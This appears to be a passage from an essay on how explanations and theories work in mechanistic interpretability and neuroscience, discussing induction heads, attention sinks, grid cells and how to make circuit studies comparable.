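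*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to things that exist in it, to describe causes and to be falsifiable. It also points out that the whole field assumes people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalize, an assumption that may be wrong. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, warns that preferring explanations that are easy to understand can lead scientists away from a true but complicated one.

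Thompson also distinguishes an explanation, which is about one phenomenon, from a theory, which may help to explain several. Most explanations in the table cover a single row, but some ideas apply to more than one case. The penalty for keeping activity non-negative helps explain both the hexagonal pattern of model grid cells and why neurons specialize. Growth that depends on the product of several strengths could explain why induction heads appear suddenly and why a neuron in a modular-addition network ends up with one frequency. These ideas are closer to Merton's theories of the middle range than any account of a single circuit is, but no one has established how far either idea extends.

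Some researchers prefer to start by building up comparisons. Frank says no well-developed theory yet predicts how biological circuits must differ from those in machine learning, so researchers have to proceed inductively, one problem at a time. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) offers some encouragement. It describes neuroscience as poor in theories but rich in models, many of which can't be reduced to one another, and argues that such models can still provide understanding. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise treats deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. For instance, a theorem about networks whose features barely change may explain why training succeeds but not how features form.

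Part of this disagreement is about the word "theory". *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) defines it as any idea or set of ideas that can help explain observed phenomena. The accounts of induction heads and attention sinks already meet that definition, but neither is close to what Simon and colleagues mean by it.

Studies of individual circuits can support general conclusions only if they are comparable, and at present most are not. Researchers varied the text for induction heads, the softmax for attention sinks and the output target for grid cells. To make the studies comparable, they could start by varying the same few things for every circuit, including the data, the architecture, the penalty on the weights and the size of the initial weights.
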